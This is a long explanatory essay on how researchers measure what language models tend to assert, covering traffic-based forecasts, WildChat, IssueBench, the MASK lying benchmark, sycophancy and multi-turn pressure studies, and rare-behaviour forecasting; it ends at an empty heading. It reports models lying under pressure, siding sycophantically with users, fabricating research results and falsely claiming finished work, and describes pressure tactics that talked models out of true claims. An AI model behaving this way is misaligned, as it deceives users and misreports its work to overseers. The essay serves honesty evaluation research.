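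In the first bracketed ratio, the model and the kind of traffic are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. The second ratio measures the effect of replaying old conversations instead of the model's own. Suppose the real rate is 100 per 100,000, replaying the model's own conversations gives 50, and replaying the old ones gives 60. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the old conversations raise it by a factor of 1.2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 1.67.

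The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may return something different the second time.

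The user's message is only part of the prompt, which matters to anyone using real conversations as a reference. If researchers collected real questions about the Wall and sent them through an API without the system prompt or web search that ChatGPT's users get, the model would receive different prompts from the ones in those conversations. The results could be further off than if the researchers had used last year's questions with the system prompt and web search included.

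The choice of users could still matter. Both sets of conversations came from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI collected them in periods only a few weeks apart. A larger change of users could have a larger effect.

Williams and colleagues made some progress with simulating tools in a separate experiment on coding tasks by OpenAI's employees. They had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses. A model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have this extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

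### Public conversations

Most researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be released. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 categories of misbehaviour in those replies with the models' real rates.

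They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A prediction of 20 cases per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate of about 2 to 220. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to determine whether a model passes a threshold. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

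Sheahan and Carroll associate six categories with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. WildChat's errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The six include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, false claims about tools and false claims of finished work, so the public conversations were least reliable for most of the categories that concern assertion. Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it either, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

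### Why rankings can agree when rates don't

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. A grader flagged each reply that contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Although the prompts were very different, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both.

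Harder prompts can lower every model's assertion rate, even by a lot, without changing the ranking, because a ranking depends only on the order of the rates. The table below gives invented assertion rates for the claim that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon.

| | Ordinary traffic | Invented audit | Meets a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 | Only in traffic |
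| Model 2 | 0.93 | 0.45 | Only in traffic |
| Model 3 | 0.85 | 0.20 | In neither |

The rankings agree perfectly, but the audit would give a badly wrong estimate of what Model 2 tells ordinary users. A high rank correlation is therefore a reason to trust either set of prompts for choosing between models, but it doesn't make the two sets interchangeable for describing one model.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations for the agreement but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave well that also appears in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor handling of uncertainty, in which case both methods measure much the same thing.

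Agreement is also easier to get when models differ a lot. Both methods showed models improving over time, but any two reasonable tests will tend to rank much better models above much worse ones. The comparison of the five OpenAI models was more demanding because it ranked them on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, and there the average correlation between the WildChat ranking and the real one was only 0.57.

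### Realistic prompts for contested issues

Real traffic may contain too few conversations about a particular claim to measure precisely how often the model asserts it. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A sample of 700,000 conversations, about the size of the one for GPT-5.4, would contain about seven of them. We would need either a much larger sample or a way to generate more prompts like the real ones.

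*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) made more prompts by separating what people ask about from how they ask. It used them to study which side models take on political issues when users ask for help with writing. Earlier studies had mostly used multiple-choice questions, which few users would send.

They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations, including WildChat. After removing non-English and obviously irrelevant messages, they used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 about political issues. They grouped similar messages and extracted 212 issues, from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. Each issue has a neutral version, such as "capitalism", a positive one, "capitalism being good", and a negative one, "capitalism being bad".

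GPT-4 also identified 8,700 requests for help with writing. Four annotators turned these into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that favoured a side, but kept the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever issue goes in the blank. This left 3,916 different templates. Combining each template with all three versions of the 212 issues gives about 2.49 million prompts.

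Röttger and colleagues tested eight models with 1,000 of the templates and collected five replies to each prompt. One of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, also classified all the replies as favouring the issue, opposing it or staying neutral, with separate labels for one-sided replies and those that briefly mentioned the other side. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" in favour, but almost never confused support with opposition. They counted a model as having a default stance if at least half of its replies to the neutral version got the same label.

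Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, of which 111 were for or against and 69 were neutral. Some of these stances were unsurprising, such as its opposition to domestic violence, but it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides opinion in the United States. The models' stances were very similar, except on a few issues such as internet restrictions in China, where the Chinese model Qwen was often neutral and the others were critical. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have different stances.

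The user's framing made a large difference. On 167 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote in favour when asked to, and on 197 it usually wrote against when asked to. But the more one-sidedly it favoured an issue by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text on request (correlation −0.65). A default stance therefore helps to predict what the model does under other wordings, so it is more than an accident of neutral wording.

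These stances aren't quite assertions. A model that writes a poem praising capitalism on request is hardly asserting that capitalism is good, just as it isn't asserting Aristotle's astronomy when it plays Aristotle. Replies to neutral requests are better evidence, since the user hasn't told the model which side to take, though a rap or a film script may still not assert anything. Röttger and colleagues suggest that others could apply their method to requests for information, which would bring what it measures closer to assertion.

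IssueBench also takes its wordings from real users, but it doesn't weight prompts by how often users send them. Every template counts equally and is paired with every issue, including combinations that users may never request, such as a rap about cryptocurrency regulation. The benchmark has equal numbers of neutral, positive and negative versions, whichever users prefer. Suppose a model favours some policy in 60% of its replies to neutral requests, 95% of those to positive requests and 5% of those to negative requests.

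| Mixture of requests | Share of replies in favour |
|---|---|
| All neutral | 60% |
| 80% neutral, 10% positive, 10% negative | 58% |
| 50% neutral, 10% positive, 40% negative | 41.5% |

If many users ask for arguments against the policy, the model will write against it more often than its default stance suggests. The top row matters most to someone who worries that chatbots push people towards one side. But measuring what chatbots add to public debate requires the real mixture of requests, which IssueBench doesn't supply.

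### Whose traffic, and which part of it?

If real user conversations are the reference, the usual conditions count as the normal ones, which brings back the problem of the glass that people nearly always pack. These conversations suit a claim about what a product tells its users, but they can't show what a model's weights dispose it to assert on a subject that the operator's instructions always block.

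Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, in the median category, they varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, and the largest changes tended to coincide with new models. Still, a rate measured in one month may not hold in the next, so a report should include the dates of the conversations.

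Different products attract different requests. For ChatGPT, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 would make about 30% fewer false claims of finished work than GPT-5.5. When it simulated its own employees using the model for coding, it predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5 and saw some cases of the model fabricating research results. These findings don't conflict, because the simulations measured different things, but neither simulation could have replaced the other. OpenAI warns against treating the employee results as a direct measure of risk to the public.

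Even within one product, a sample of real conversations may be unrepresentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 on these difficult cases. But OpenAI cautions that the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations where models were likely to make mistakes.

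Privacy rules remove other conversations. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for the questions they find most sensitive. We can work out how much such gaps could matter in the worst case:

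Overall rate = share included × rate among included + share excluded × rate among excluded

Suppose the included conversations make up 80% of the total and have an assertion rate of 0.90. The rate among the excluded ones could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 0.72 and 0.92. The true rate is probably much closer to 0.90 than to 0.72, but collecting more conversations of the included kind would not narrow the range.

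The traffic can also be weighted by message or by user. Williams and colleagues sampled messages, so a person who sends a hundred counts a hundred times as much as a person who sends one. Suppose one user sends 90 messages disputing the truth about the Wall, and the model asserts the truth in half of its replies. Ten other users ask once each, and the model tells all of them the truth. The assertion rate is 0.55 per message but about 0.95 per user. The per-message rate is more relevant to how often the model states the truth, while the per-user rate is more relevant to how many people hear it.

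Finally, real conversations contain the loaded questions that an appeal to normal conditions would exclude. We could remove them, but the remaining prompts would no longer represent actual use, and we would again have to decide which prompts are normal. We could also keep them and report the rate for each kind of prompt alongside the overall rate, so that readers can work out the rate for users who send a different mix of prompts.

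That only works for kinds of prompts that are common enough to turn up in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, it still relies on people and programs that search for prompts that cause them.

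## What do pressure and worst-case prompts show?

With enough searching, one can usually find a prompt that makes a model assert a falsehood, but it is less obvious what we can learn about the model from that. Suppose a model tells neutral users that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. A travel company then puts the model on its website, with instructions to help sell a tour of "the wall you can see from the Moon". When a customer asks whether the slogan is true, the model answers yes.

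### Three readings of one answer

On one reading, the prompt reveals a disposition. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so on Lewis's analysis the model was already disposed to assert the myth when a sale depends on it. The circumstances are also plausible, since companies use chatbots to sell things.

We could also say that the company's instructions mask a disposition, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. The model still tends to deny the myth, and this tendency would show again if the company deleted the instructions.

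The "yes" could also be a mimic. The model may appear disposed to assert this particular myth when it would have endorsed any slogan the company had chosen. The Hater of Styrofoam similarly makes a dish look fragile. The comparison is imperfect because the Hater is separate from the dish, whereas the model's readiness to go along with an operator comes from its own training.

These readings compete less than they seem to, because each concerns a different disposition. One "yes" could do all of the following:

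| Disposition | Effect of the company's instructions |
|---|---|
| To deny that the Wall is visible from the Moon | Mask it |
| To assert that the Wall is visible from the Moon | Mimic it |
| To assert whatever helps the operator sell | Reveal it |

Further prompts can show whether this table is right about a given model, or whether the neutral questions happened to miss a broad disposition to assert the myth.

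| Test | Broad disposition to assert the myth | Mask and mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pressure | The model keeps asserting the myth | It returns to the truth |
| Apply the same pressure in favour of the truth | It still tends to assert the myth | It asserts the truth |
| Apply the same pressure to unrelated falsehoods | It asserts few of them | It asserts many of them |

The first test is informative only in the same conversation as the pressure. In a new conversation, the model has the same weights and no trace of the pressure, so it will answer a neutral question as it did before. Even within one conversation, a model that returns to the truth may still have a narrow disposition to assert the myth when a sale depends on it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody strikes it.

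### How MASK counts lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known truth value. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when under no direct pressure to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. If the model contradicts that belief under pressure, the分 answer counts as a lie.

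For a typical yes-or-no claim, the test runs as follows:

1. Give the model a situation in which a false answer would serve some other goal, such as protecting an employer's reputation, and record its statement.
2. In separate conversations, ask a neutral question about the claim three times, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."
3. If the three answers agree, ask two related questions. If any answer doesn't fit with the others, record that the model has no belief.
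4. Have a model judge work out which version of the claim each reply supports.
5. Count a lie if the statement contradicts the belief. An evasive statement or a missing belief doesn't count as a lie.

When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They tried to leave out prompts that offered new evidence, which might reasonably change a model's belief, and obvious role-play, which wouldn't deceive anyone.

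The table gives some of the original results. The last column counts an example if the model lied in any of ten runs.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 35.8% |

The tiny Llama model lied least often, but it was also honest least often, because it usually evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A low rate of lying is therefore weak evidence that a model tells the truth under pressure.

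If GPT-4o had a 44.5% chance of lying on every example, it would have lied at least once in ten runs on 99.7% of them. The actual figure, in the last column, was 63.0%, so on more than a third of the examples it never lied. Whether it lied depended heavily on the prompt, as we would expect if it had fairly stable dispositions to lie in some situations and not in others.

The rates don't measure how often models lie under pressure in general. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, people wrote the pressure prompts while testing them on seven named models. Ren and colleagues also kept a prompt only if an AI gave a deceptive reply to it. This fails the check that Hauska's objection suggested, because the selection required seeing replies. The problem is smaller for models that weren't used in the selection, but the prompts had still worked on similar models.

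### Why should the neutral answer be the belief?

Suppose a model denies the myth about the Wall when the question is neutral and asserts it under pressure. The contradiction doesn't show which answer expresses the model's belief. If we took the answer under pressure as the belief, the neutral answer would be the lie. MASK's verdict depends on treating neutral prompts as the normal conditions for belief.

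That isn't always how we judge people. If a man says over dinner that he isn't afraid of dogs and then runs from one, we believe he is afraid. Someone might similarly say that a model gives the answers that look best when a neutral question resembles an exam, and shows its real view when something is at stake.

Ren and colleagues' consistency checks don't answer this objection, because all of the questions they compare are neutral. The "helpful assistant" system prompt is also less neutral than it sounds, since Wang and Suresh found that a similar one changed how models discussed public institutions. A better defence of MASK is that the pressure gives the model a reason to make the false statement regardless of what it believes. A chatbot selling a tour would have reason to say that the Wall is visible from the Moon even if it had overwhelming evidence to the contrary. Its answer is therefore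 poor evidence of belief, unlike the behaviour of the man running from the dog, who has no comparable reason to pretend.

About a quarter of the examples include no neutral questions. Instead, the system prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. The test assumes that the model believes the fact because it is in the prompt, so its evidence of belief is the operator's information rather than the model's answer to a neutral question.

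Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-4o after removing the pressure. Once it had replied to a pressure prompt, they sent a follow-up message that took it out of its role and asked whether its last answer was true. Excluding evasive replies, its self-reports agreed with MASK's classification in 83.6% of cases.

This figure covers honest replies as well as lies, so it isn't the share of lies that GPT-4o admitted to. In the main results, lies made up about 67% of GPT-4o's replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies. If the mix was the same here, a model that said it had lied after every reply would have agreed with MASK about 67% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed more often than that. With the same mix, GPT-4o would have admitted to about 76% of its lies even if every disagreement concerned a lie.

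In most cases the model seems to have returned to its neutral answer within the same conversation, which supports the view that the pressure masked a tendency to assert the truth. This is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the follow-up message is itself a prompt that invites a certain kind of answer. Any judgement of honesty risks this kind of circularity.

### Newer scores

Some newer models lie far less on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports an honesty score of 95.4% for that model, the same as for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The score is 100% minus the rate of lying, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored 73.4%. A blog post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, objects that the score also rises when models become more evasive or less consistent.

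The improvement isn't universal. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to lie more (correlation −0.60 between computing power and honesty). *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a partial account of a later replication, reports that most of the seven newer models still fit that pattern, but two were much more honest than would be expected from it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said this raised no serious concerns at present because it had built the model for programming and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

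Developers can also train against this kind of lying. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of deception. Such training may change a model's dispositions generally, or only in situations that resemble the ones in training. We can't tell which from a higher MASK score alone. Scores are also hard to compare over time because the test has changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a version called "MASK-Rectified".

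In a test from the Rochester Institute of Technology, each model supplies the claims as well as the neutral answers. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) reports that a model writes some truths and lies and checks which are which, and then a user repeats misinformation to it. Some of the five models went along with claims they had just identified as false. Claude was among the more resistant models, while Gemini and DeepSeek were among the less resistant.

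### Arguing from both sides

MASK's pressure prompts mostly push a model away from the truth, so they can't show whether it would go along with the opposite pressure. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026). Their simulated user argued for a claim in one conversation, argued against it in another, and was undecided in a third. They tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion and pension reform to the shape of the Earth.

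Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations. In the direct version, the user kept asking for the model's opinion, more insistently each time. In the indirect version, the user argued about the topic but never asked for the model's opinion. Another model then classified the final reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, staying balanced or refusing to engage.

Nogueira and colleagues call a model sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both the user who supported the claim and the user who opposed it. They say it has a position if it took the same side in at least two of the three conversations and never took the other.

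| Model | Sycophantic, direct | Sycophantic, indirect | Has a position, direct | Has a position, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 50.0% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% | 39.5% | 21.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% | 21.1% | 2.6% |

Across all 13 models, the median rate of sycophancy was 50.0% with direct questions and 78.9% with indirect ones. When a model sides with whoever is speaking, its agreement is weak evidence that it tends to assert the claim itself. For most of these models, a single conversation in which the model ends up supporting pension reform is likely a mimic of that tendency. The figures for Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 show that models needn't behave this way.

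The results also depended on the topic. With direct questions, the nine larger models nearly always stood by the scientific consensus on topics such as evolution and homeopathy. In the indirect version, some of them made concessions to users who argued against evolution, vaccines or human-caused climate change.

We shouldn't attribute the whole difference between the two versions to pressure. In the indirect version, the judge looked at whether the model conceded the user's arguments, because a model rarely states an opinion unless asked. But a model can concede that an argument is strong without asserting its conclusion. Each simulated user also presented different arguments, and on contested topics it may be reasonable to move towards the side whose arguments one has just heard. Such a shift is much harder to justify when the topic is the shape of the Earth.

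### Twenty turns of pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol and colleagues ask whether some claims are so central to a model that it keeps asserting them even when it can't answer an objection. People usually treat "2 + 2 = 4" this way. If a stranger seemed to prove that the sum was 5, most of us would assume the proof contained a mistake.

They tried to talk models out of five such claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used four general kinds of pressure: casting doubt on whether the model could know anything, appealing to personal trust, using the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticising its way of arguing. None of this included evidence about the claim itself.

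Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and got every model to give way. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones withstood the appeals to trust that had worked on their predecessors, but not the philosophical arguments and criticisms that followed.

How robust a model looks in a test like this depends on how long the testers keep trying. In a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted on all five claims. In the revised version, these models also eventually give way.

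A model that gives way under pressure may assert the falsehood, as GPT-4o did when it declared the Earth flat and went on to describe how the horizon would look. Or it may suspend judgement, in which case it asserts the truth less often but the falsehood no more often. We need to distinguish these two outcomes, but the published results combine them.

They also don't show how often either happened. The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any of them. A model that gave way in a fifth of its runs would still have about a two-thirds chance of a recorded failure, if the runs were independent. On a proportional analysis, a failure may therefore be only an Achilles' heel, like the weak corner of the concrete block. It does show that there are conditions under which the model won't assert the claim, which is what the researchers wanted to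 know.

Knowing whether the models returned to the truth afterwards would help us tell whether these conversations masked their tendency to assert it. The paper's chart follows each conversation for 20 turns and marks whether a model that had given way later returned to its original claim in all five runs. But the pressure continued throughout, and elsewhere the paper says the researchers stopped a run as soon as the model gave way. So the study doesn't include a clear test with the pressure removed.

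Another possibility is that the models were pretending. Sokol and colleagues told them not to treat the falsehood as a supposition, and excluded replies that presented it as one. They acknowledge that a model might still have been playing along without saying so. GPT-4o's description of the horizon doesn't rule this out, since a novelist could write the same thing about an imaginary flat world.

### From a sample to the worst prompt

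Neither MASK nor this study shows how often real users will send a prompt that makes a model assert a falsehood. Average and worst-case results both describe the same set of probabilities, one for each prompt. The assertion rate is the average of these probabilities, and the worst case is the prompt at one extreme.

Rare prompts hardly affect the average but can still matter a lot. If one prompt in a million is of a certain risky kind, we should expect about 1,000 of them in a billion queries. Even if all 1,000 made the model repeat the myth about the Wall, the overall rate at which it asserts the truth would fall by at most 0.000001. A random test of 1,000 prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

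Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from such prompts without having to find them first. A prompt that hasn't produced a bad reply may still have a small probability of producing one, and some prompts come closer than others. Their method uses the riskiest prompts in a small sample to predict the riskiest in a much larger one:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate the probability p that each produces the behaviour.
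2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to scores that only one prompt in 100,000, or one in a million, would reach.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability of repeating the myth is 0.0001 and the highest is 0.001. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so we multiply it by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

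| Rarity of the prompt | −log₁₀ p | Probability of repeating the myth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 0.054 |

On this forecast, each of the 1,000 riskiest prompts in a billion has at least a 5.4% chance of leading the model to assert the myth, so together they should produce at least 54 false assertions. This forecast is possible even if no reply in the original sample contained the myth.

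Many small risks can also add up. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour:

Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.00001 probability of failing independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample, was too low 72% of the time. The share of forecasts within a factor of ten was 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

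Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute. But an assertion can be worded in many ways, so a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to what we need. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. None of the experiments measured false assertions about ordinary facts, but the method could be applied to them, since it requires only a recognisable behaviour and a probability for each prompt.

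A factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether a model passes a fixed threshold. The largest extrapolation tested was a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold. The ten highest scores can also change from one sample to the next, and a small sample may contain no scores from the extreme end of the range.

The forecasts also assume that the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution. "The worst prompt" means the worst among a given number of draws from that distribution, so even a worst-case claim depends on the choice of distribution. The claim could change if schoolchildren wrote the prompts instead of journalists.

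A program that searches directly for harmful prompts may find something far worse, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a prompt could be too rare ever to come up in use. The program could also miss failures that users would run into. Similarly, in OpenAI's comparison, a test using prompts that had defeated earlier models predicted changes in real use less well than a random sample of conversations did. But a random sample of past conversations can't represent a user who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt in response. To learn what that user could make a model assert, someone has to search the same way, and the result will depend partly on the searcher's skill and patience.

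## Is there one right set of prompts, or does it depend on the purpose?

A teacher who recommends a chatbot to a class wants to know what it will tell thirteen-year-olds about the Great Wall. A security reviewer wants to know whether a determined visitor could make the same chatbot repeat the myth on a museum's website. They would test it with very different prompts, yet both could describe their results as what the model is "disposed to assert". Each set of prompts may be right for its purpose, or one may give a more accurate picture of the model.

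Philosophers offer at least four answers to this question. We could choose the prompts based on the purpose of the description, the function of the model, or success in prediction. Or we could accept that when reasonable sets of prompts disagree, there is no yes-or-no answer about whether the model is disposed to assert something. Some of these ideas began as accounts of belief, so they need adapting to apply to assertion.

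### Letting the purpose decide

Someone can be tall for a jockey but short for a basketball player, and neither comparison is the uniquely correct one. Similarly, what a model is disposed to assert might depend on which prompts we consider, and the right prompts would be those that suit the purpose of the description.

Schwitzgebel gives a similar reason for his account of belief. We care what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because we want to know which birthday presents would please her and what she might privately think of a new boyfriend who wears them. For language models, he recommends attributing belief* wherever the attribution is good enough for the purposes at hand.

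Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply a similar idea to research. They want researchers to observe models in many kinds of conversation, varying the weights, the fixed instructions, the user's prompts, the available tools and how much earlier conversation the model receives. They leave open how finely to divide the prompts because different inquiries need different levels of detail. For example, "Can you see the Wall from the Moon?" and "Is the Wall visible from the Moon?" could count as one prompt in a study of public misinformation, but they have to count as two in a study of prompt sensitivity.

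A purpose determines only which question is asked, not whether the answer is correct, even when people choose the purpose to get the answer they want. If a company reports that its model tells the truth about the Wall in 98% of replies to neutral questions, the company's motives don't affect whether that figure is correct. It misleads only if readers think it applies to all users.

A more serious limitation is that a purpose rarely determines how much weight each prompt should get. The teacher knows whose questions matter, but she needs evidence about her pupils to know how many will take the myth for granted.

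### Letting the function decide

A purpose belongs to the person describing the model. Someone might object that a false reply is a mistake by the model's own standards, regardless of who is asking or why. This is why it is attractive to appeal to function, as Millikan does for hoverflies.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how researchers could test whether one of a model's internal states is wrong. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the state that normally tracks grammatical number encodes "plural", change it to "singular", and see whether the model writes the right verb. If it does, the state probably misrepresented the subject.

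Researchers could try something similar when a model agrees with a user who assumes the myth about the Wall. If the internal states that normally separate true claims from false ones still mark the myth as false, the prompt has changed the model's answer without changing what the model represents. That would be a principled reason, independent of anyone's purpose, to call the prompt an interference.

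But that would be a reason only if the relevant function is to tell the truth, and training may also have given the model the function of agreeing with users. Examining the model's internal states can show how it came to agree, but not which function should decide whether the reply counts.

### Letting the predictions decide

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute this view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In Dennett's version, anything is a believer in the full sense if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. On their formulation, a system has beliefs and desires if and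 only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

For assertion, the corresponding proposal is to prefer the prompts whose answers best predict the model's other replies. Neutral questions would deserve their special status if their answers predicted what the model says under other wordings, what it recommends and what it mentions in passing. There is some evidence that they do. Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability predicted most of its decisions about the same case.

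Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add a demand for generality. They doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, so they look for an internal representation of truth, which should meet four requirements:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic and does not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
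- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it by the same method in every subject area.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output.

A representation that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail the uniformity requirement. So would one that stored truth in the same place for both subjects but with the signs reversed for one of them, because researchers would have to read it differently for each subject. All four requirements come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it is meant to make the representation useful to us. It would let researchers work out what a model believes in areas where they don't already know the answer.

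Earlier attempts to detect truth in a model's internal activity show why generality matters. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained for this purpose. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences, so they had apparently learned something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite some weak evidence against uniformity from another team, which found that the direction that seemed to encode truth differed between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

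The requirement concerns internal representations, but we can also apply it to prompts. Suppose that answers to neutral questions predict a model's other replies about geography, but only answers to detailed case histories predict its other replies about medicine. Then no single set of prompts would serve for both subjects, and it would be unwise to generalise from neutral questions about the Wall to everything the model asserts.

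We can't choose the most predictive account until we say what it should predict. In the invented Great Wall figures, p is the claim that the Wall is not visible from the Moon. The model asserts p at an average rate of 0.953 on neutral questions and rewordings, weighted by their shares of user traffic, and 0.575 on prompts that assume the myth or dispute the answer. One analyst forecasts 0.953 for every prompt, while another forecasts 0.953 for the first group and 0.575 for the second. We can score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the model asserts p and 0 if it doesn't.

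If 1% of the prompts assume the myth or dispute the answer, the second analyst's average error is lower by only about 0.001, which hardly justifies a more complicated account. If 40% do, the difference is 0.057. So whether the best account of the model mentions its tendency to give way depends on how often users assume the myth or dispute the answer. Asking for good predictions in as many kinds of circumstance as possible would again require us to decide what counts as a different kind.

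Another difficulty is that models' outputs change across prompts. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats this instability as evidence against models having stable states like beliefs. An interpretationist could respond by treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, but a single conversation is too narrow for our question about what the model is disposed to assert.

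### In-between cases

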